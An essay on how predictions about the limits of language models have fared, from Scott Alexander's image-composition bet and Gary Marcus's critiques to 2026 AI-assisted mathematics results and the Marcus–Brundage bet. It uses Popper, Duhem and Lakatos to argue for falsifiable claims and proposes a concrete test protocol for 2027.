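He declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). Google's Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and a farmer holding a basketball. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, had its professional raters look at the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the robot wasn't much of a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the later results:

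| Date | Model | Scenes right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the bet's official judge agreeing that he had won |

GPT-4o drew all five on the first try. In hindsight, Alexander thought the raters had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some details right by coincidence.

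The optimists were right that models would improve, but some were far too confident about how quickly. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%, but no model won until 2025.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected to his claim that AI had mastered this skill. Marcus had thought the bet was stupid from the start, because a developer can build training data for any known problem. He asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

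Contamination could explain some of GPT-4o's success on the five published scenes, but the improvement clearly went beyond them. Marcus himself found that the model could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and one of Alexander's readers got good results from altered versions of two of Marcus's older prompts. But GPT-4o also failed on a harder prompt from Alexander, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth.

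Alexander compares the model's failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. Marcus sees a limitation inherent in LLMs. Marcus's stage prompt can't separate the two explanations because he requested many things and strange things at once. Requesting five ordinary characters, and then a five-legged dog by itself, would have been more informative. If the model could draw the five characters but not the dog, the length of the request wouldn't be the problem.

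Marcus also predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Challenges chosen before the answer

Alexander picked his examples after a better model existed, whereas the LessWrong writer eggsyntax picked them before. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024) named the three results that eggsyntax found the most convincing evidence against general reasoning in LLMs. They concerned rearranging stacks of blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a visual rule from a few examples.

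Four months later, OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) reports what had changed:

| Test | Before | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| Blocks, with the usual words disguised | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| ARC-AGI, public puzzles | 9% | 21.2% |

The disguised version matters most because researchers had replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, so that a block might "feast" another block, to stop models from relying on examples they had seen. The researchers who reported o1-preview's scores on the blocks problems were among the best-known sceptics about planning in LLMs, so they are unlikely to have made the test too easy.

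The other results are less impressive. A score of 21.2% is still low on puzzles that smart people find reasonably easy, and ARC Prize reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, did about as well in a tenth of the time. A reader discredited the planning challenge by finding that the paper behind it was full of errors. One problem, for example, depended on a travel time that the question didn't give. The test was bad, so discrediting it is no evidence that models improved.

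After this, eggsyntax went from 65% to 80% confident that the current architecture, with tools, would get as far as original AI research. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which seems reasonable for two real improvements and one discarded test.

The improvement counts against Sotala's claim if the reasoning training behind o1-preview was ordinary further development, because models then overcame, without a breakthrough, failures that had been some of the best evidence for a limit. If the training was itself a breakthrough, the improvement supports the view that LLMs needed one.

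### Sotala's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

eggsyntax also warned Sotala that people who predict what LLMs can't do have a bad record. We can now check the three parts of Sotala's forecast in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*: rising scores on benchmarks and on problems that a computer can verify, little that was new, and little generalisation beyond those fields.

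The second part has failed, and mathematics alone is enough to show it.

Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*.

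In July, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to 1884. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. If such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, counting a mirror reflection as a negative sign, it was supposed to have an inverse that is also built from polynomials. It could then never send two points to the same place. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) prints the map from Alpöge's post, which sends a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

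- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The factor is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substituting the numbers. Verifying the answer takes a few minutes, although people had missed it for more than a century.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was nothing like that. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search and Claude developing the arguments. By the final stages Claude had far surpassed him, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s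 hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had come any closer to solving it.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is a novel result even if its ingredients turn out to be familiar, because nobody had been able to prove the theorem for 167 years. A defender of Sotala could still say that the models only recombined known ideas. There is some support for saying this about an earlier result, OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that the October proof used many things people had already "toyed with". At first glance, though, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

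Sotala correctly predicted that reasoning models would make progress mostly where correct answers are easy to test. Scores kept rising, and the most striking progress came in a field where a computer can check the answers. But he wrongly assumed that such progress wouldn't lead to much that was new. A system that can reliably tell a valid proof from an invalid one can search for proofs that nobody has written.

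The third part is still open. Marcus wrote on X that there is no evidence that success on highly verifiable maths problems carries over to everything else, and that we don't know how many attempts failed. However many failed, models have still produced something new. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they can generalise to unfamiliar games, though players can also see when they have solved a level. Current models still get some easy questions wrong. None of this cleanly tests, for example, consistency in a long story, where Sotala had noticed no clear benefit from extended thinking.

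To estimate how much the failed part should count against Sotala's main claim, suppose that such a year in mathematics had a 10% chance if LLMs need new breakthroughs to reach AGI and a 40% chance if they don't. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who had given the claim a 50% chance would then give it 20%. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case would choose numbers closer together and drop less, but it's hard to see why the first number should be higher than the second. However, the models that made that progress in mathematics are reasoning models, and Sotala had already become much less sure that those wouldn't change his view.

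### Why old failures disappear and new ones keep coming

Alexander reads this history as showing that specific claims about what AI can't do tend to be disproved within a few years. Sotala suggested the opposite reading in his reply to eggsyntax. Since the first LLMs, some people have said that LLMs can't reason in a really new way, and with each release, others have said that the new model finally can. Sotala thought at the time that the second group kept being wrong.

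The mathematics of 2026 has weakened his version of the claim, but a more modest version still holds, that each generation of models has shown new odd failures. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton changed well-known puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Reasoning models often failed these, even when they could solve differently worded problems that required the same logic. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test with small changes to school-level problems. Scores often fell by more than 60%, even for the best models. But models that did better on the original problems also tended to do better on the changed ones (a correlation of about 0.72), so there was some general improvement.

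Both readings can be true, because predictions that models will never do a particular task can keep failing even if there is always some task they can't do. Suppose a model fails 20% of easy questions, and a critic publishes 15 of its failures. In one scenario, each new generation halves the failure rate. In another, this kind of model can't answer 2% of easy questions, and each generation halves only the remaining failures.

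| Generations later | Of the 15, still failing (no limit) | Tries to find a new failure (no limit) | Of the 15, still failing (2% limit) | Tries to find a new failure (2% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 40 | 3.2 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 160 | 1.9 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5,120 | 1.5 | 50 |

In both worlds, most of the list is gone after three generations and the critic can still find new failures, so an optimist and a sceptic could each cite half of the record. The worlds differ clearly only later, in how many tries it takes to find a new failure. That number keeps growing if there is no limit and levels off if there is one. If developers train their models on the published list, the columns about the 15 become useless, but the number of tries remains useful as long as the questions are new.

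Marcus accepts something like this measure. He wrote in 2022 that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and in 2025 that counterexamples will be much harder to find once we really have AGI. He found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour, but he didn't say how many prompts he tried, so we can't compare that search with the 150 prompts he and Davis published in 2020.

A little evidence about the trend comes from *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents a method for automatically finding and grouping a model's failures. Across generations of models, whole categories of failure disappeared, and the remaining ones were in increasingly specialised areas of science. This fits the world without a limit better, but the search could have missed simple failures of a kind it wasn't looking for.

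The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the critics' habit of finding new examples. He saw Marcus and Davis's lists as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and scientists are supposed to design sharper tests as they learn more. That seems right for the question of how human minds work. Pinker treats how to build better AI as a separate question, and there it does matter if AI systems pass every sharper test within a year or two.

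### What the record leaves open

Suppose we take GPT-4's fifteen out of fifteen at face value. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a run of successes into a forecast. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After 15 fixes in 15 cases, the chance that later models will fix the next m failures as well is 16 / (16 + m):

| New failures | Chance that later models fix all of them |
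|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |

Judging by the record of earlier failures, it's very likely that later models will fix the next one, but quite unlikely that they will fix all of the next hundred. So "the next model will get this right" is usually a safe bet about a single failure, but it doesn't follow that no failures will remain.

Even the 94% is too precise, because the fifteen prompts weren't a random sample of things LLMs couldn't do in 2020. Marcus and Davis looked for failures that were short, funny and easy to explain, and Alexander chose among those. Short questions with obvious answers may be the easiest kind to fix. A short question can't test whether a model can keep a novel consistent, so the fifteen prompts don't show whether problems like that get fixed.

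People also remember failed predictions selectively. Lists of things AI "would never do" contain mostly claims that have since proved false, while optimists' mistakes get less attention. In 2020, Alexander expected models with around 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) by about 2022, and Vitor reminded him that they hadn't arrived.

The record also doesn't show how developers fixed the failures. If they trained on the published examples, a fix is little evidence about the next failure. If they changed the method, it may be little evidence about the old one. Marcus, for instance, would count it as a paradigm shift if an LLM became one component of a larger system with a memory for storing and retrieving explicit statements. Some of today's agents are fairly close to this, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a traditional symbolic program,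 to check the logic. Marcus could therefore accept every success since 2022 and still say that scaling alone didn't produce them. Alexander could answer that developers succeeded by adding to LLMs rather than replacing them. A longer list of fixed failures won't settle this disagreement unless it also includes what changed between the model that failed and the one that passed.

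## State a claim about limits so that it can be proved wrong

Marcus and Alexander can agree about every failure that developers have fixed and still disagree about AGI, partly because their broadest claims don't rule out any particular result. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper argues that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

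Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save a child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority. The murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the rescuer needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that the theory couldn't explain, and he considered this a weakness. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a certain amount. Astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found no bending, which would have proved the theory wrong.

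However, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, a prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone. It also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

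Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit in 1915.

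Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed in 1970 that we call such a revision progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only explains away the awkward result. Both of Le Verrier's planets were reasonable proposals, because each gave astronomers somewhere to look. If he had replied to the failed search by saying that the second planet was invisible, he would only have been rescuing the theory. Lakatos also thought that a degenerating line of research could recover, so one bad excuse isn't enough reason to abandon it.

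### Excuses that fit any result

Sceptics who say that LLMs can't handle new problems must also assume which problems are new. When a model solves one of these, they can drop that assumption rather than their claim and say that the solution must have been in the training data, which is hard to check. In a comment on Sotala's essay, eggsyntax wrote that nobody seems to have a good way to tell what is in or out of distribution (like or unlike the training data) for a model that has absorbed so much of human knowledge.

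Without such a method, people may conclude that a problem was outside the training distribution just because the models failed on it. Marcus describes Apple's puzzle results as a failure to reason reliably beyond the distribution, on classic problems like the Tower of Hanoi. But textbooks and websites explain classic problems over and over. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks might still be outside the distribution in some useful sense. If the only evidence for that is that the models failed, however, it doesn't explain why they failed.

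A sceptic can turn the training-data excuse into a prediction by saying that the model will fail on new versions of the problem, such as the variations that Nezhurina and colleagues wrote. Some past claims were bolder. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports that some people in the field argued as recently as 2020 that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Their claim was definite enough that everyone could see it was wrong.

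Optimists can explain away any failure just as well by saying that the next model will fix it. There is always a next model, so no failure can prove them wrong. R&D World quotes Marcus complaining that for a quarter of a century he has heard that the solution will come next year with a little more data.

Adding a date to a claim helps only if the person who made it explains what went wrong when the forecast fails. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Each forecast can be proved wrong. For example, a single digital task that people still do better at the end of 2027 would refute the newer one. But Musk replaced the old forecast without explaining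 what had gone wrong, and someone who keeps doing that can never be proved wrong about the general idea.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon to expect AGI, includes a more careful version of the optimists' argument. Tsvi asks what justifies expecting future successes on the basis of past ones. A listener compared fixing LLMs' shortcomings to whack-a-mole, because a new one appears as soon as you fix the last. On this view, anyone who expects superintelligence soon should also expect obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. Tsvi's opponent replied that AI developers who fail to fix a shortcoming can try again. He added that the labs had already moved beyond pure scaling twice, by training models on human feedback for ChatGPT in 2022 and by training them to reason in 2024.

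That is a decent reason to expect more fixes. But if developers get unlimited retries, no number of failures counts against the claim that they will eventually succeed. The claim needs a deadline, and Tsvi reports that his opponent gave one, putting the chance of a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself by 2029 at about 50%. One outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but people can score it along with his other forecasts.

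### When it is fair to change the test

People often accuse others of moving the goalposts when they drop a test that a model has passed. Dropping it is fair if there is evidence, apart from the pass itself, that the test was a poor measure. For example, the model may fail on fresh variants, or the questions may contain errors. It helps to ask whether the same objection would have led you to ignore a failure. The objection that one of eggsyntax's planning problems leaves out a travel time passes this check, because the omission makes the problem a poor test whether the model gets it right or wrong.

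Twilight Patriot's *Can Machines Think Redux* is a harder case. The blogger had asked AI models to list the Super Bowls in which the winning score was a prime number. Every model failed, although each could list the scores and the primes separately. The blogger's explanation was that sports scores and prime numbers almost never appear together in training data, so the models couldn't think about both at once. Eleven months later, models passed most of the time by writing code to sort the scores. The blogger didn't count this as evidence that LLMs think as well as people, because a person with the list wouldn't need code. The blogger then moved on to two new tests.

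The objection about code is reasonable if the claim is about what a model can do unaided. But a model has to connect the two subjects to write a program that checks Super Bowl scores for primes, and the blogger's explanation was that it couldn't connect them. So the passes count against that explanation. Repeating the test with code switched off would have shown whether the code mattered.

The blogger also dismisses gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad because the questions weren't written to be hard for AI. He or she warns against tests by professional AI researchers too, because they have jobs to protect. Each objection has some merit, but together they leave mainly the tests that critics devise by looking for failures, and when an AI passes one of those, the critic can devise another.

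Optimists can also change the standard, making AGI easier to claim. Marcus and his co-authors complain that some people now define AGI as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work, which replaces a claim about minds with one about jobs. People can reasonably make the new claim as long as they don't give it the old claim's name and prestige.

Anyone who changes a test should also keep the old result on record. If you predicted that no LLM would pass the Super Bowl test, you were wrong, even if you now have good reasons to think it was a bad test of intelligence.

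### What Sotala specified and what he left out

Sotala does better than most people who write about limits. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, he named a crux, whether scaling would again improve generalisation as fast as it used to. He also gave his doubts about reasoning models a probability of 70%, then publicly lowered it to at most 30% when a commenter gave him a good argument. That moved his odds from 7:3 to 3:7 or lower, so he treated the argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4 against his view.

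But Sotala didn't say how to measure the crux. In the comments, eggsyntax questioned whether scaling had stalled, having never seen a numerical estimate showing smaller gains from each increase in computing power. Sotala had no such data. He pointed to OpenAI's decision to stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers, but admitted that this might reflect OpenAI's own problems. They agreed that the trend mattered but couldn't tell whether it had changed.

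Sotala also gave neither a probability nor a deadline for his main claim. The commenter who changed his mind about reasoning models did suggest a date. At the time, models reasoned for at most 30,000 to 70,000 tokens before answering, and their scores rose with the length of the reasoning. The commenter expected scores to keep rising up to at least a million tokens. For the commenter, the crux was whether Sotala's observations would still hold in late 2025, or perhaps in the first half of 2026 if such long reasoning took longer to arrive.

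The commenter attributes the failures to short reasoning and predicts what longer reasoning will do, which is close to what Lakatos asks for. But the commenter didn't say how many of Sotala's tests a model had to pass, or how often. Both dates have now passed, and the results are mixed. GPT-5 won at tic-tac-toe when it could think first, but Claude Opus 4 misjudged a limit of ten sentences, so each side has evidence to cite.

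### The market on three obvious questions

Alexander set up a market about Marcus on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors?* resolves to yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three "extremely obvious questions" that an average teenager could certainly answer but a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. Alexander excludes bizarre tricks, such as the word SolidGoldMagikarp, which confused some GPT models because of a quirk in how software splits text into tokens.

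In October 2025, the market put the chance of a yes at 43%. In March 2026, a smaller market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions*, put the chance that "pure LLMs" will still make stupid errors at 50%. It is unclear what will count as a pure LLM when the products people use can run code.

The market about three questions usefully sets a date and requires more than one failure, all of them repeatable. Traders complained mostly about the rest of the wording. One asked whether a very specifically worded question would count as a trick if people understood it and the model didn't. Another solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi to see whether a teenager could, made no mistakes, and found it so tedious that they thought few teenagers would finish. A third was almost certain that people would settle the market by the general mood at the time.

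The terms also allow an unlimited search for a suitable question, so a yes is much easier to get than it sounds. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged nearly five mistakes per affected family of prompts, and other leading chatbots do worse. Each family has four prompts, with four attempts at each, so any family with five wrong answers must include a prompt that the model got wrong at least half the time. At least one suitable question therefore probably exists already, if Alexander accepts questions with pictures.

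The bigger problem is that we wouldn't learn much if Marcus found three questions. Alexander expected him to find failures in GPT-4 and still thought that such failures would keep getting fixed. We would learn more if Marcus couldn't find three, because someone who believes that LLMs have a deep limitation should expect him to find them easily.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus's bet with Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, sets a much higher bar. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and describe four as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts, and four for the most proficient people:

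| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

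If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, but that forecast is too old to be much of a guide now.

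Marcus, one of the parties to the bet, wrote on 2 September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". He seems to have used a stricter standard than the bet's, which lets judges give AI credit for a task that nobody has tried if they think it is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

Of the ordinary tasks, video games are probably the closest to being completed. Current models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, although its games are simple, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after Marcus's count. A judge could call it a discovery of Nobel calibre or reject it because Alpöge steered the work and the task allows little or no human involvement. Claude also showed with this proof that it can produce millions of lines that a computer can check, but the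 last task is to translate other people's proofs into that form. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage changed that task to 20 papers from different areas, and the AI has to get all of them right. They also limited how much extra reading a paper may require, but left the number of pages to be announced.

A win for Brundage would be more informative than a win for Marcus. Brundage needs eight tasks, and only six are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so at least two must come from the last row. Even if an AI did all six and translated the proofs, he would lose unless it could also write a great book or screenplay or make a major discovery, which hardly any people can do. Marcus wins whether AI manages none of the tasks or seven, so his winning wouldn't show that LLMs need breakthroughs. The number of tasks completed would be better evidence than who won.

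Bets on benchmark scores avoid most arguments about wording because anyone can check the scores. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones include scoring more than 80% on every task in MMLU (a set of exam questions) and more than 90% on a set of maths problems. But Sotala expects benchmark scores to rise even if LLMs can't reach AGI, so a bet like this can't test his claim.

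### Ten forecasts with odds attached

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits specific forecasts that the blog's author made in January. In each of five areas, the author picked one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those odds were right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

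By 13 August, the author judged that AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple visual novel, was probably done. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it hadn't yet made a coherent four-minute film. None of the harder tasks was clearly done. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding, for example.

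One of the harder tasks was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had solved more than a dozen open problems by then, but readers objected that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper. The author had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but the forecast's wording was "write a paper". The author also used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether somebody had probably completed the birthday party task without telling anyone. A forecaster should specify whether an undocumented success counts.

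The author hadn't decided in advance what these results would mean for larger questions, such as whether AI would soon take over AI research, and was still thinking about it in August.

### A complete test

"Models will always fail at some untrained easy task" is untestable as it stands. Nobody can prove it, because that would require testing every future model. Nobody can disprove it either, because a long search that finds no such task might have missed one. To make it testable, its supporters have to give up "always" and limit the search. Here is one way to do it:

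| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The best public model on 1 December 2027 will persistently fail at least 4 of 200 new, easy questions |
| Which model | The public model that then leads Humanity's First Exam |
| Who writes the questions | Ten people who believe the claim and don't work for an AI company |
| How many | 30 each, written in November 2027; the organisers use the first 200, in random order, that pass the human check |
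| Human check | 20 adults without special training answer each question, with no time limit, and at least 19 get it right |
| Settings | Highest thinking setting, code allowed, web search off, a new chat for every attempt |
| Persistent failure | At least 5 wrong answers in 10 attempts, then at least 10 wrong in 20 more |
| Result | 4 or more failures support the claim, 0 or 1 count against it, and 2 or 3 are a draw |

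People who believe the claim write the questions because they have the most reason to find hard ones. They may study past failures but may not test their questions on any model. Otherwise, they could keep only the questions that models failed, and the result would depend on how long they had searched.

The model can't have trained on questions that people wrote after its release, but it may have seen similar ones. A sceptic who wants to dismiss a success for this reason has 30 days to find a public page, older than the model, containing a question with essentially the same solution. The developer approves the settings before the test and can't blame them for a failure afterwards. These rules limit the excuses that Duhem and Quine warned about, because each side has to decide in advance which auxiliary assumptions it may later blame.

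The second round of attempts removes most flukes. A question the model gets wrong 20% of the time would meet both conditions only about once in 12,000 tries, while one it gets wrong 80% of the time would meet them 99% of the time.

The last step is to write down how much each result would change your mind about the larger claim that LLMs need breakthroughs to reach AGI. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports the best strict score on Humanity's First Exam so far. That model gave about 48 wrong answers, so it can have failed at most 24 of the 544 prompts, or 4.4%, at least half the time. The rate on unscreened questions is probably lower.

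Suppose, then, that the 2027 model will persistently fail either 2% or 0.5% of the new questions. If LLMs need breakthroughs, the higher rate has a 70% chance of being the true one, and if they don't, it has a 30% chance. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance of at most one failure in 200 questions is 9% at the higher rate and 74% at the lower one. If breakthroughs are needed, the chance of that result is therefore 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 74%, or about 28%. The other figures come from the same calculation:

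| Persistent failures | Chance if breakthroughs are needed | Chance if they aren't | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 28% | 54% | 34% |
| 2 or 3 | 31% | 27% | 53% |
| 4 or more | 40% | 18% | 69% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how likely each result is, is 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The changes are modest because a model on course for AGI could still have some odd failures in 2027, and a model with a deep limitation could do well on 200 short questions. Someone who thinks the test should change the probabilities more has to choose more extreme percentages, and then has to lower their confidence in their view more if the result goes against it.

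The example has two weaknesses. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but ten sceptics may all use the same trick. The organisers could count each trick only once, though people would argue about which questions share one. The human check is also imperfect, since a question that only 80% of people get right would pass it about 7% of the time. A second group of people should therefore answer the final 200 questions to measure how easy they are.

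The format also favours the models. Planned Obsolescence's author admits choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Short questions leave out the slips in fiction that Sotala found most telling. To include those, the organisers would have to use stories and replace the answer key with human readers. They would get fewer results for the same money, and the readers would sometimes disagree.
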